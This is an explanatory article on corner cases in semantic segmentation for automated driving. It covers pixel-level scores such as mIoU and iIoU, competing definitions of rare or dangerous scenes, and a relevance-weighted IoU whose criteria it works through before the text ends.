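# Corner cases in semantic segmentation for automated driving: how to decide which rare scenes matter

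## What does a segmentation network report, and what does its usual score hide?

Semantic segmentation assigns one class, such as road, person or car, to every pixel of an image. Automated vehicles use neural networks to do this for each frame from a camera filming the street. These networks tend to fail in corner cases, which are, roughly, unusual scenes or inputs that may defeat a perception system, such as a mattress on the motorway or low sun shining straight into the lens. However, many corner cases are harmless, and some ordinary scenes are dangerous. Whoever chooses which scenes to collect, label and test therefore needs to know how much an error would matter in each. The score that most researchers use to grade segmentation does not help much with this because of how it adds up pixels.

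### From image to path

The network takes in a colour image, which is three numbers per pixel, and computes one value for every class at every pixel. Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021), in *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, write this down as a function that gives each pixel a vector with one entry per class. Usually a step called the softmax rescales the entries into probabilities $p_{i,s}$, which add up to 1 at each pixel $i$. The final label is the class $s$ with the largest probability:

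$$\hat{m}_i = \arg\max_{s}\; p_{i,s}$$

Labelling each pixel with its most probable class discards the probabilities. A pixel with probability 0.48 for person and 0.45 for pole is labelled "person", just like a pixel with probability 0.99 for person. The rule also does not allow for "none of these", so a network with 19 classes gives one of 19 names to any object. The labelled image does not separate individuals either, so three pedestrians shoulder to shoulder appear as a single region. In *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, a survey of datasets for road safety, Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025) consider this particularly restrictive in traffic, where one pedestrian may matter far more than another.

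A planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path, needs information about where the vehicle can drive and what it must not hit. Segmentation can supply both, and Cheng and colleagues list free-space detection and finding the edge of the road as typical uses. But a flat image contains no distances in metres, so other sensors have to supply them. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), its robotaxis get 3D geometry from lidar (laser ranging), a "semantic overlay" from cameras, and velocities from radar, which also works through heavy rain and fog. The planner can then search the free space for a path that keeps a safety buffer around everything solid.

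Not every driving system in 2026 works in these steps. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo also lets training signals run through its whole model, but it keeps explicit intermediate outputs. These include objects, semantic attributes and elements of the road layout, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), and the company uses them to check the vehicle's decisions on board, run simulations and evaluate the driving. Neither of Waymo's posts mentions labels for single pixels, so it is unclear how far these outputs amount to segmentation in the strict sense. NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software, which Mercedes-Benz uses in the CLA, runs an end-to-end stack next to a classical safety stack. Waymo maintains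 that pure end-to-end systems did not meet its safety bar. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants would also favour Waymo's head start, and regards the debate as open.

Several recent end-to-end planners use segmentation as a training aid. *PRIX* (2025) trains a camera-only planner with an added penalty for wrongly labelled pixels, on the grounds that imitating recorded trajectories is not enough. In *NativeDrive* (2026), training the planner to also produce a semantic map of the current image raised its score from 88.11 to 88.82 on NAVSIM, a benchmark that grades planned paths out of 100 on criteria such as collisions, progress and comfort. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues, 2026) uses a segmentation network as a teacher, only during training. The network's labels separate the parts of the image that matter for driving (road, vehicles,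 pedestrians, signs, lights) from those that do not (sky, vegetation, buildings), and the planner learns to suppress the latter. With this method, six planners gained between 0.31 and 1.01 points on a harder version of NAVSIM.

These are small gains, and a planner can do well without them. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, trained their best planner with no perception task. They aligned its internal features with those of a large pretrained vision model, and it scored 92.3 on a test where the human reference scores 97.9. In a comparison on another planner, perception tasks helped mainly when the vision model was less suitable, and they narrowed the spread between five vision models from 2.7 points to 0.5. So explicit segmentation still has a role, but increasingly as a training signal or a check,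 and less as the planner's only source of information. In a vehicle that runs no segmentation, a wrongly labelled pixel cannot directly cause a crash, but someone still has to judge what matters, as someone did when putting buildings on the irrelevant list.

### The dataset behind most of the numbers

Most studies of how much segmentation errors matter rest on one dataset, Cityscapes. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues recorded it from a moving car in 50 cities, mostly German, from spring to autumn, and describe it in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016). Annotators labelled 5,000 images finely by hand, each taking more than an hour and a half including quality control. Another 20,000 images got rough labels in under seven minutes each. Researchers check predictions against hand-drawn labels like these, called the ground truth. The labels are not perfect, since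 different annotators who labelled the same 30 images agreed on 96% of the pixels. The finely labelled images are split into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing.

For the Cityscapes dataset, Cordts and colleagues defined 30 classes and dropped those that were too rare, which left 19 for scoring. Two are for people (person and rider), six for vehicles (bicycle, motorcycle, car, bus, truck and train) and eleven for the surroundings: road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation, sky, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic sign and traffic light. None is for animals or lost cargo, so a network with these 19 outputs has to assign a deer on the road to one of the other classes. The team also deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow, which they thought need specialised datasets. Both decisions are sensible for a benchmark, but they mean that the standard collection of street scenes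 leaves out a good part of what an engineer worried about rare scenes would want to look at.

### Counting pixels

To score a prediction, researchers compare it with the ground truth one class at a time. Take the class person. A pixel is a true positive (TP) if both the prediction and the ground truth assign it to person. It is a false negative (FN) if only the ground truth does, and a false positive (FP) if only the prediction does. Intersection over union, or IoU, divides the correct pixels of class $s$ by all pixels that either side assigns to it, and mIoU is the mean over all $S$ classes:

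$$\mathrm{IoU}(s) = \frac{TP_s}{TP_s + FP_s + FN_s}, \qquad \mathrm{mIoU} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathrm{IoU}(s)$$

Cityscapes' *Benchmark Suite* takes the counts over the whole test set, not image by image, and excludes pixels that the annotators marked as void. The best network in the 2016 paper reached 67.1% on the test images. Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues trained a more recent network for their study of corner cases, *What Does Really Count?*, and it reached 80.23% on the validation images.

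Now take an invented image with 20,000 person pixels. The network finds 18,500 of them and labels nothing else as person, so that

$$\mathrm{IoU}(\text{person}) = \frac{18{,}500}{18{,}500 + 0 + 1{,}500} = 0.925$$

An IoU of 0.925 is a very good score. The 1,500 missing pixels might be a thin rim around each of ten people the network found, or they might be one child it missed entirely while outlining the nine adults nearby perfectly. The score is the same in both cases because the formula uses only pixel totals.

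These two results have very different consequences for a planner that relies on the labels. Cheng and colleagues take the example of a camera whose image is 1,080 pixels high and spans 10 metres at a distance of 50 metres. Each pixel then covers about 0.93 cm, so any reasonable safety buffer absorbs a rim one pixel wide. By the same arithmetic, 1,500 pixels in one clump cover about 0.13 square metres, roughly the silhouette of a toddler. If the network labels that clump as road, the planner receives free space where the child is standing, though lidar or radar may still detect the child. Because a wrong pixel may be harmless or may belong to a person the network missed, Cheng and colleagues consider the link between a wrong prediction and a safety problem weaker in segmentation than in object detection.

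Pooling the counts over many images further reduces the missed child's effect on the score. Suppose each of the 500 validation images contained 20,000 person pixels and the missed child were the only error in the whole set. The IoU for person would be 0.99985, and that loss would lower the mIoU over 19 classes by less than 0.00001.

Breitenstein and colleagues object that mIoU gives every pixel equal weight regardless of its class, position or relevance, and they propose an IoU that weights each error instead. Their objection holds within a class but only partly across classes. Each class contributes one nineteenth of the mean however few pixels it has, so an error lowers the score more in a small class than in a large one. This extra weight depends on how few pixels the class has, whether it consists of cyclists or fences, so it does not measure danger.

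Cordts and colleagues saw part of the problem from the start. They warned that IoU favours objects that cover a large area of the image, and they added a second score for people and vehicles, the instance-level IoU:

$$\mathrm{iIoU} = \frac{iTP}{iTP + FP + iFN}$$

Here $iTP$ and $iFN$ are weighted pixel counts. Each pixel's weight is the average size of a person in the data divided by the size of the person it belongs to, so a small figure counts as much as a large one. In the invented image, losing a rim of 7.5% of the pixels from each of the ten people still gives 0.925. Missing the child gives 0.900, because the network found nine people out of ten. The two errors now get slightly different scores, but the score would also be 0.900 if the network had instead missed an adult behind a fence on the far side of the street.

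An experiment in the same paper shows how much detail a prediction can lose and still score well on plain IoU. Cordts and colleagues reduced the resolution of the ground truth, enlarged it again and scored the result as if it were a prediction.

| Reduction factor | mIoU (%) | Mean iIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.2 | 92.6 |
| 8 | 90.7 | 82.8 |
| 32 | 75.4 | 53.7 |
| 128 | 50.6 | 21.1 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because iIoU leaves out classes such as road and sky that have no individual instances. Still, it is clear enough that coarse labels remove small objects long before they lower mIoU much. The choice of score can also change which network looks best. In the 2016 comparison, the network with the highest mIoU (67.1%) had an iIoU of 42.0%, while another with an mIoU of 66.4% had an iIoU of 46.7%.

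### What would make an error matter

Neither score depends on where the child is, whether the vehicle is heading towards her, or how often such a scene occurs. Four terms help to keep these things apart. *Relevance* is how much a scene, an object or a pixel matters for the driving task: a pedestrian stepping off the kerb has a lot of it, a cloud has none. *Exposure* is how often a vehicle meets a kind of scene per kilometre or hour of real driving. *Severity* is how bad the harm is if an accident follows. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity, and in its simplest form it is a product:

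$$\text{risk per km} = \text{exposure per km} \times P(\text{accident} \mid \text{scene}) \times \text{severity}$$

Definitions of risk vary. Huang and colleagues, for instance, define objective risk as the probability of being involved in an accident, regardless of severity, and subjective risk as a driver's estimate of that probability.

Rarity alone is a poor measure of how much a scene matters, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a vehicle meets a mattress on the motorway once in a million kilometres and crashes in one of ten such encounters. Suppose it also meets a child walking between parked cars once in a thousand kilometres and has an accident in one of ten thousand such encounters. Both scenes then cause 0.1 accidents per million kilometres, although the mattress is a thousand times rarer, and the accident with the child is probably more severe. More than half of the people killed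 on the world's roads are vulnerable road users (pedestrians, cyclists and others without a vehicle body around them), according to World Health Organization figures that Huang and colleagues cite. Their survey accordingly divides the things that deserve a driver's attention into anomalies and "pertinent entities", which are normal but critical, like a pedestrian or a traffic light.

A scene's frequency in a dataset can also differ from a vehicle's exposure to it. Cityscapes contains almost no snowfall because its team did not record in it, but a car in Oslo drives through snow every winter. At an hour and a half of labelling per image, a team can afford to label only a fraction of the unusual scenes its vehicles record. It therefore has to decide which ones are most worth labelling, training on and testing.

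## What makes a scene a corner case?

A team needs a definition of corner cases before it can decide which are most worth labelling, but researchers have not agreed on one. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein et al., 2021) defines them as data that occur infrequently or represent a critical situation, which includes rare but harmless scenes as well as common dangerous ones. More exact definitions are based on what is in the scene, what errors a network is likely to make on it, or whether the training data contain anything like it.

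Four scenes help to compare definitions of a corner case: a traffic jam, light fog, an unknown animal standing beside the road, and a child stepping out from behind a parked car. Suppose the network was trained on Cityscapes, which has no fog and no class for animals.

### Definitions by content

*Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) defines a corner case as a "non-predictable relevant object/class in relevant location". The definition rests on the idea that a situation is no great problem if the driving system can predict it, because the system will then react appropriately. All three conditions must hold. An aircraft that suddenly enters the picture is unpredictable but almost never relevant to driving. A pedestrian who moves erratically belongs to a relevant class, but is not a corner case if far enough from the vehicle and its future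 path.

Their detector has three parts. A segmentation network labels every pixel, and only pixels of the eight classes that can move (person, rider and six kinds of vehicle) count as relevant. A second network predicts the current frame from the frames before it, and subtracting the real frame gives an error $e_t(i)$ for each pixel $i$ at time $t$. The third part adds up the squared errors of the relevant pixels $R_t$, with more weight for pixels lower in the image:

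$$\epsilon'_t = \sum_{i \in R_t} e_t(i)^2 \left(1 - \frac{h_i}{H-1}\right)$$

Here $h_i$ is the pixel's row, counted from the bottom, and $H$ is the number of rows. The weight falls from 1 in the bottom row to 0 in the top row. It is a rough substitute for distance, which a real vehicle would typically measure with lidar. Finally, Bolte and colleagues rescale the scores so that the lowest-scoring frame of the chosen footage gets 0 and the highest gets 1.

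If the chosen footage is a single drive, some frame will score 1 even if nothing unusual happened. This does little harm when an engineer wants the hundred strangest frames from a large recording, but an onboard warning system needs a fixed reference. Bolte and colleagues suggest validation footage as one option.

The team tried the detector on a Cityscapes demo video. The score was highest when a woman suddenly crossed the street in a bend, which most drivers would consider a corner case. It also peaked when an oncoming car was close to the vehicle. Oncoming cars are common, so this peak may mostly reflect how badly the second network predicts fast-changing pixels. The team knew of no dataset with labelled corner cases, so they could not measure how many the detector missed or how often it raised a false alarm.

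In *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021) adopt Bolte's definition, sort corner cases into five levels, and give several concrete examples of each.

| Level | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Local outlier | Dead pixels, or a leaf on the windscreen |
| Pixel | Global outlier | The setting sun blinds the camera |
| Domain | Domain shift | Heavy snow, or driving on the left after the Channel Tunnel |
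| Object | Single-point anomaly | A bear in a residential street |
| Scene | Collective anomaly | A demonstration, or a rush-hour traffic jam |
| Scene | Contextual anomaly | A fallen tree on the road |
| Scenario | Risky (known, dangerous) | Overtaking a cyclist |
| Scenario | Novel (unknown, harmless) | Joining a motorway for the first time |
| Scenario | Anomalous (unknown, dangerous) | A person steps out from behind a parked trailer |

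In theory, the levels run from easiest to hardest to detect, regardless of danger. A blinding sun is on the lowest level even though it can hide a pedestrian, while a novel scenario, which by definition adds no danger of collision, is on the highest. Such a scenario probably could not contain an unpredictable object in a relevant location, so the list is wider than the definition it adopts.

These levels apply only to cameras. Heidecker, Breitenstein and colleagues (2021), in *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving*, extended them to radar and lidar and grouped them into layers:

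- The sensor layer has a hardware level, for faults such as a dead pixel or a broken mirror in a lidar, and a physical level, for effects such as an overexposed image or a black surface that returns no laser light.
- The content layer takes over the domain, object and scene levels. A lidar example is a cloud of dust that looks like a solid object.
- The temporal layer holds the scenario level, such as a car weaving across its lane.
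- The method layer is for cases that come from the network itself, for instance from gaps in its training data.

The method layer does not fit the idea of a content list, because a scene in it may look entirely ordinary to a person.

Scenes are harder to sort into these categories than the tables suggest. Bogdoll and colleagues put glare on the physical level, a pedestrian in costume on the object level, and a pedestrian who briefly disappears behind a turning car on the scenario level, as a "risky scenario". Breitenstein and colleagues call a very similar scene, the person behind the trailer, an "anomalous scenario", although the two papers share two authors. Both labels can be right, since "risky" means that the training data contained such a scene and "anomalous" means that they did not. But then nobody can classify the child behind the parked car without knowing what the training data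 contained.

Scenes that experts list as corner cases are not necessarily hard for a given network. In a test described in *A Semi-Automated Corner Case Detection and Evaluation Pipeline* (2023), experts listed seven cases, including glare from oncoming headlights, traffic jams, traffic cones and people in wheelchairs, and a script searched for them in nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore. The list matched more than a quarter of the 122,778 labelled objects in the validation data, partly because the search for rain returned every object in every rainy scene. The search found no wheelchairs. An object detector that uses camera and radar missed 57% of the matched objects on average. The paper gives about 50% as the expected miss rate for a detector this weak, so the result is little evidence that the list picks out hard objects.

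Another objection, raised by Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *ExceptionDrive*, is that a taxonomy of objects or appearances is not enough for testing planners, because the risk depends on where the hazard is, whether it conflicts with the vehicle's path and which responses are possible. The same parked van may require the vehicle to stop, yield or drive around it, and a hole and a fallen load may look different but constrain the vehicle in the same way. They therefore sort 21 kinds of hazard into six families by the planning problem they pose, such as sudden emergence, lane blockage and intersection conflict.

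Luo and colleagues built test cases by editing hazards into real scenes from nuScenes, often making several versions of a scene with a different hazard in each. They kept 3,181 edited versions and marked the area in each that the vehicle must not enter. Seven planners produced paths into that area in 78% to 92% of these cases. These are not crash rates, because the planners could not correct their course as they came closer. Still, classifying a hazard as object-level does little to help a planner that steers through it this often.

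### Definitions by the model's loss

A different approach starts from how badly the network is likely to do. A loss is a number for how wrong a prediction is, for example 0 for the right label and 1 for a wrong one. Under the loss-based definition, a corner case is a relevant sample for which even the best choice of label has an expected loss above a threshold $\tau$, once each possible error has a weight for its relevance:

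$$\min_{\hat{y}} \int w(x, y, c)\; \ell(\hat{y}, y)\; p(y \mid x)\, dy \;>\; \tau$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the true label, $\hat{y}$ the predicted label and $\ell$ the loss, and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of each true label given the input. In segmentation the integral becomes a sum over the classes. The weight $w$ can depend on the input, the true label and the context $c$, which covers everything else relevant to the task, such as the distance to an object, the weather or the conditions the vehicle is designed for. A cyclist a few metres ahead would get a higher weight than one far down the road.

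The weight can change whether a patch of the image is a corner case. Suppose the network gives a patch a probability of 0.9 for road and 0.1 for person, and the threshold $\tau$ is 0.5. With equal weights of 1, the best label is "road", with an expected loss of 0.1, so the patch is not a corner case. Now suppose the patch lies just in front of the vehicle, so the weight is 20 if it is a person. The label "road" then has an expected loss of $20 \times 0.1 = 2$, and the label "person" has $1 \times 0.9 = 0.9$. The smaller loss is above the threshold, so the patch is a corner case. If the same patch were far away and the weight for a person were only 2, the label "road" would have an expected loss of 0.2, and the patch would not be a corner case.

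A toy problem with two classes and two features per sample shows the same effect. Without weights, the expected loss is high along the boundary between the classes, where many samples are ambiguous but unimportant. Samples farther from the boundary have a low expected loss even when they matter for the task. Multiplying the expected loss by a weight map gives the important samples higher values than the rest. The samples that stand out are then largely those the map already marked as important, so the example illustrates the formula but does not show how to choose the weights.

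Corner-case status is temporary under this definition. If the network in the patch example trains on more people in similar clothing and then gives the patch a probability of 0.98 for person, the smallest expected loss is $1 \times 0.02 = 0.02$, well below the threshold. The child is in as much danger as before, but training on more images like hers would now improve this network very little. The verbal version of the definition also requires that more samples of the same kind be likely to improve the network, but the formula omits this condition. An image so blurred that no amount of training would help can therefore exceed the threshold without meeting the verbal definition.

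The formula also needs trustworthy probabilities. Nobody knows the true $p(y \mid x)$, so the network's output has to replace it during driving. This works if the network is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the pixels it gives a 0.9 probability of being road are road. One common correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw values by a single number $T$ before the softmax. Engineers choose $T$ so that the probabilities fit the validation images as well as possible. This changes the confidence but not the predicted labels.

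When a network is overconfident, the expected loss can miss the cases that matter most. If the network gives the patch a probability of 0.999 for road, the expected loss of that label is only $20 \times 0.001 = 0.02$, even if a child is standing there. A tester could find the error by comparing the label with ground truth, which a vehicle on the road does not have. Temperature scaling helps little, because it is reliable only when new images resemble the validation images, and many corner cases do not.

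### Definitions by the training data

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, leave out relevance and loss and look at what the network has learned from. Let $P_D$ be the distribution of images $x$ and labels $y$ in the training data $D$. A new image is a corner case if and only if

$$P_D(x, y) \approx 0$$

Such cases come in two types. In a semantic corner case, the image as a whole looks familiar but part of it shows something new, so that $P_D(y) \approx 0$ for the label of that part. The unknown animal on an otherwise normal street is an example. In a covariate corner case, the labels are familiar but the whole image looks different, so that $P_D(x) \approx 0$ while $P_D(y) > 0$. Fog, darkness and a noisy sensor can cause this. An image can be both, as when it shows lost cargo in fog.

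Taken literally, the formula would cover almost every new photograph, since hardly any matches a training image pixel for pixel. In practice, which images count as corner cases depends on how one estimates the density of similar images and what threshold one sets. For covariate cases, Schmidt and colleagues run each image through the encoder, the first stage of a segmentation network, and average the output over the image to get one list of numbers. They then estimate how densely the training images' lists cluster around that list, for instance by fitting a mixture of Gaussian distributions. For semantic cases, they use existing networks that mark unknown objects, and they show examples such as a bear and a frisbee but report no new measurements.

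Schmidt and colleagues tested their density estimate on covariate cases, with Cityscapes as the familiar data. They compared it with a simpler method, the average uncertainty over all pixels, using two segmentation networks, U3HS and Prior2Former. The score is AUROC, the chance, in percent, that a method ranks a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50.

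| Unfamiliar data | Density estimate | Mean uncertainty, U3HS | Mean uncertainty, Prior2Former |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC (fog, rain, snow, night) | 99.89 | 29.52 | 44.87 |
| A2D2 (streets in Germany) | 99.86 | 37.02 | 18.50 |
| Indian Driving Dataset | 99.78 | 9.51 | 70.16 |
| Rainy Cityscapes | 99.07 | 44.58 | 49.65 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 84.50 | 50.22 | 66.01 |

The density estimate separates the datasets almost perfectly, except for Foggy Cityscapes. It does about as well on A2D2, which Schmidt and colleagues include as a minor shift, as on snow and darkness. A2D2 comes from German streets, like most of Cityscapes, so the detector may be reacting partly to a different camera. Foggy Cityscapes adds artificial fog to Cityscapes images, so the detector cannot rely on a camera difference there. An AUROC of 99.89 therefore shows that the detector recognises unfamiliar images, but not how many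 of them would cause a problem.

The low AUROC values for mean uncertainty are a problem for the loss-based definition, because a detector that computes expected loss from this uncertainty would miss many of the images it should flag. An AUROC below 50 means that the network tended to be less uncertain on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, as U3HS was on four of the five datasets. Schmidt and colleagues attribute this partly to poor calibration and partly to averaging, which hides local patterns.

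Schmidt and colleagues suspected that light fog is hard to detect because it barely affects the network. To check this, they split Foggy Cityscapes into its three fog densities and compared the AUROC of the density estimate with the mIoU of the two networks.

| Fog density | AUROC | mIoU, Prior2Former (%) | mIoU, U3HS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 67.81 | 75.79 | 58.81 |
| 0.01 | 87.21 | 73.64 | 56.18 |
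| 0.02 | 98.50 | 68.49 | 51.89 |

As the fog thickens, the detector recognises it more easily and both networks do worse. The correlation between AUROC and mIoU is −0.93 for Prior2Former and −0.96 for U3HS. But each correlation uses only three points, and three unrelated random points would give a correlation of at least 0.93 in strength, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. Any two quantities that change steadily with fog density would also correlate strongly. The result is consistent with the suspicion but is only weak evidence for it. mIoU can also stay high when the network misses a child.

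Schmidt and colleagues' other fog experiment is less favourable to the definition. They added artificial fog to Lost & Found, a dataset of small obstacles on the road, and tested how well the two networks marked the obstacles. They measured average precision, which is higher when a network marks more of the obstacle pixels with fewer false alarms. From clear weather to the densest fog, U3HS's score fell from 55.8 to 50.1 while Prior2Former's rose from 66.6 to 69.6, so the same unfamiliar images were a problem for only one of the networks.

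Small sensor faults are hard to detect with the density estimate. When Schmidt and colleagues covered part of the image with a white box, the detector was unreliable for boxes smaller than 0.7% of the image. In a 1,920 by 1,080 image, that is about 14,500 pixels, nearly ten times the 1,500 pixels of the toddler at 50 metres in the earlier example. A fault large enough to hide a small child can therefore meet the definition of a corner case and still go undetected.

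### Where the definitions disagree

Which of the four scenes count as corner cases depends on the definition. Some entries below also depend on details of the scene or the network. In the training-data column, the familiar data are again Cityscapes.

| Scene | Unpredictable relevant object | Level in the content list | Relevance-weighted loss | Unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic jam | Usually not, slow traffic is easy to predict | Scene | Only if the network is unsure about nearby vehicles | No, if the data contain dense traffic |
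| Light fog | Not by itself | Domain | Only if it makes relevant objects unclear | Borderline |
| Unknown animal beside the road | If it may run into the road | Object | If the weight is high and the network is unsure | Yes, semantic |
| Child from behind a parked car | Yes | Scenario | Only if the network is unsure about the child | No |

Schmidt and colleagues argue that content lists are subjective, using the traffic jam as an example. They point out that the lists treat a jam as an anomaly, while the Level 3 systems of BMW and Daimler, in which the car drives itself under set conditions, work only in jams. This is a good argument against treating jams as dangerous in general, but it does not show whether a segmentation network can handle long rows of vehicles that partly hide one another, since a commercial system has other sensors and drives slowly in a jam. Schmidt and colleagues are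 still right that the lists are subjective, because someone has to decide when dense traffic becomes a jam. The 2023 pipeline defined a jam as at least ten vehicles travelling in the same direction as a slow-moving ego vehicle.

Schmidt and colleagues object to the loss-based definition because relevance weights are ambiguous and the result depends on a specific model. The first objection is sound, since two engineers who choose weights of 5 and 20 for the same pedestrian will end up with different corner cases. The second is weaker, because Schmidt and colleagues' own detector also depends on a model, using features from a trained network. In their Lost & Found experiment, the effect of fog also depended on the network. A team choosing images to add to its training data needs to know where its own network fails.

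Defining corner cases by unfamiliarity instead of relevance can include harmless scenes and miss familiar ones that matter. A strange animal grazing behind a fence is a semantic corner case even if it endangers no one. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) make a related point about monitors, the components meant to discard unsafe predictions while a system runs. They argue that researchers should grade a monitor by whether it catches wrong predictions, since a model may label an unfamiliar input correctly and a familiar one incorrectly. In their experiments, very good detection of unfamiliar inputs could give a false impression of safety, and ranking monitors by it did not identify the ones best at catching errors.

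A child hidden behind a parked car does not count as a corner case if the term covers only scenes with new labels or a new appearance, since people and parked cars are common in the training images. Schmidt and colleagues recognise this and regard such scenes as a matter of behaviour more than perception, because a careful driver slows down near parked cars knowing that children may appear. They call these "observability" cases, since the current image lacks the necessary information, and leave them to future work.

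That is reasonable while the child is completely hidden. Once part of her is visible, however, perception matters a great deal, because every frame in which the network fails to detect her leaves less time to brake. Breitenstein and colleagues suggest training networks to prioritize vulnerable road users who are just coming into view, so that a few visible pixels are enough to detect a person. A team that collected only images unlike its training data would have no particular reason to look for such scenes.

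The definitions also differ on when a scene stops being a corner case. For Schmidt and colleagues, it stops once images of that kind are in the training data. But a network can train on fifty images of deer and still label the next deer as vegetation. Under the loss-based definition, the deer remains a corner case until the expected error falls, provided the network's probabilities are calibrated well enough to reveal the problem.

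The loss-based definition is therefore the best starting point of the three for a team choosing scenes by their importance for safety, if it is paired with a check for unfamiliar images to catch cases where the network is confidently wrong. This definition is also the least complete, because it accounts for safety only through the weight $w$, whose value the formula does not specify.

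## How can segmentation errors be weighted by their relevance?

The loss-based definition does not specify how much extra weight an important error should get. In *What Does Really Count?* (2023), Breitenstein and colleagues compute a weight for every pixel from properties such as its distance from the camera and the kind of class confusion, and include these weights in the IoU. An error on a nearby pedestrian then lowers the score more than an equally large error on a distant hedge. They score the same images with and without the weights and treat a type of corner case as relevant if the weights lower the score.

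### The formula

In ordinary IoU, every wrong pixel counts once. The weighted version multiplies each false positive and false negative by the weight $w(i)$ of its pixel $i$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_w(s) = \frac{\sum_i TP(i,s)}{\sum_i TP(i,s) + \sum_i \big(FP(i,s)+FN(i,s)\big)\,w(i)}$$

Here $TP(i,s)$ is 1 if pixel $i$ is a true positive for class $s$ and 0 otherwise, and $FP$ and $FN$ work the same way. True positives are not weighted because they pose no risk. The weights can therefore increase the penalty for missing part of a nearby child, but not the credit for detecting her. Weights above 1 lower the score, weights below 1 raise it, and if every weight is 1 the score is the ordinary IoU. The mean over all classes is the weighted mIoU, or mIoU$_w$.

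Each weight is an average over $N$ criteria. Criterion $n$ gives the pixel a value $\omega_n(i)$ between 0 and 2, and a factor $\lambda_n$ sets how much that criterion counts:

$$w(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n\,\omega_n(i)$$

Breitenstein and colleagues choose factors that average 2. A pixel with 1/2 on every criterion then gets a weight of $2 \times 1/2 = 1$, so 1/2 is the neutral value of a criterion. They do not list the individual factors, so the worked weights below assume that each is 2.

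A toy example in the paper shows the effect. A predicted rectangle partly overlaps the true one, with an IoU of 0.47, which means 1.13 wrong pixels for every correct one. The example has two criteria, distance and class, and sets both factors to 1. For a person close to the camera the criteria are 1 and 2, so the weight is 1.5:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_w = \frac{1}{1 + 1.5 \times 1.13} = 0.37$$

For a person far away, the same overlap gets 0.46.

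The paper's statements about its weights are slightly inconsistent. It gives the range of $w$ as 0 to $4N$, which would be 0 to 20 with five criteria. But no criterion exceeds 2 and the factors average 2, so $w$ cannot exceed 4, and the worst possible error counts only four times as much as a neutral one. The paper also calls a pixel relevant when a criterion is above 1, although with its chosen factors any value above 1/2 raises the weight. A threshold of 1 is right only for the toy example, where the factors are 1. With factors of 2, the nearby person in that example would get a weight of 3 and a score of 0.23. These inconsistencies do not change the reported results if the team's software follows the formula.

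### Five criteria

The evaluation happens offline. The network labels an image, and the team computes the five criteria from its output, the ground truth and a depth map that comes with Cityscapes.

*Crowdedness* measures how often the classes person and rider appear in a window of 128 by 256 pixels (1/64 of a full Cityscapes image) around the pixel. Breitenstein and colleagues expect more errors and more danger where many people are close together. A window with few people gets the neutral 1/2, and one with almost none gets less. A child alone on the road some way ahead therefore gets no extra weight from this criterion.

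The *confidence* weight is 1 minus the network's largest class probability, rescaled to run from 0 to 2, so pixels with less confident predictions get more weight.

*Unusual location* compares the predicted class with the places where that class normally appears. For each class $s$, the team counts the training images in which pixel $i$ belongs to it, $n_{i,s}$, and divides by the count at the pixel where the class is most common:

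$$P(i \mid s) = \frac{n_{i,s}}{\max_j n_{j,s}}$$

The weight is $1 - P(i \mid s^*)$, again rescaled, where $s^*$ is the predicted class. In Cityscapes, people appear mostly in the background and slightly more often on the right, and cars appear to the left and right but rarely straight ahead. Because the weight depends on the predicted class, it has the awkward effect of giving a falsely detected person in the middle of the road more weight than a missed one. The false detection gets a high weight because people rarely appear there, while a real person labeled as road gets a weight close to 0 because road is common at that location.

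*Time to collision* requires speeds, which a single image does not contain. Breitenstein and colleagues assume 50 km/h throughout, a common limit on larger German city streets, and a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, which gives a critical distance of up to 60 metres. At that speed the vehicle covers about 35 metres before it reacts, which leaves 25 metres for braking at about 3.8 m/s², well short of an emergency stop on a dry road. The neutral value lies at about three quarters of the critical distance, or 45 metres. This fits a weight that falls in a straight line from 2 at the camera to 0 at 60 metres:

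$$\omega_4(i) = 2\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{60\ \text{m}}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the depth of the pixel. Breitenstein and colleagues consider the inclusion of velocity an advantage over plain distance. But with one speed for every pixel, time to collision is depth divided by a constant, so the criterion cannot distinguish a pedestrian walking towards the lane from one walking away. It also measures the time until an object reaches the plane of the camera, not the vehicle, so a person on the far pavement gets the same weight as a person in the lane at the same depth.

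*Confusion cost* depends on which class the network mistook for which. The team sorts the classes into four categories: drivable surface, static objects, vulnerable road users and non-human road users such as cars. It then assigns a cost $c$ to each confusion between categories, using the maximum abbreviated injury scale, which grades a casualty by the worst single injury. The version in the paper runs from 0 (no injury) to 5 (critical), and the team adds property damage and death. It links these outcomes to estimates of what such accidents cost in dollars. Labelling a vulnerable road user as drivable surface costs the most, because the result can be death or an injury of grade 4 or 5. Labelling a car as drivable surface comes second. The criterion is

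$$\omega_5(i) = \tfrac{1}{2} + c$$

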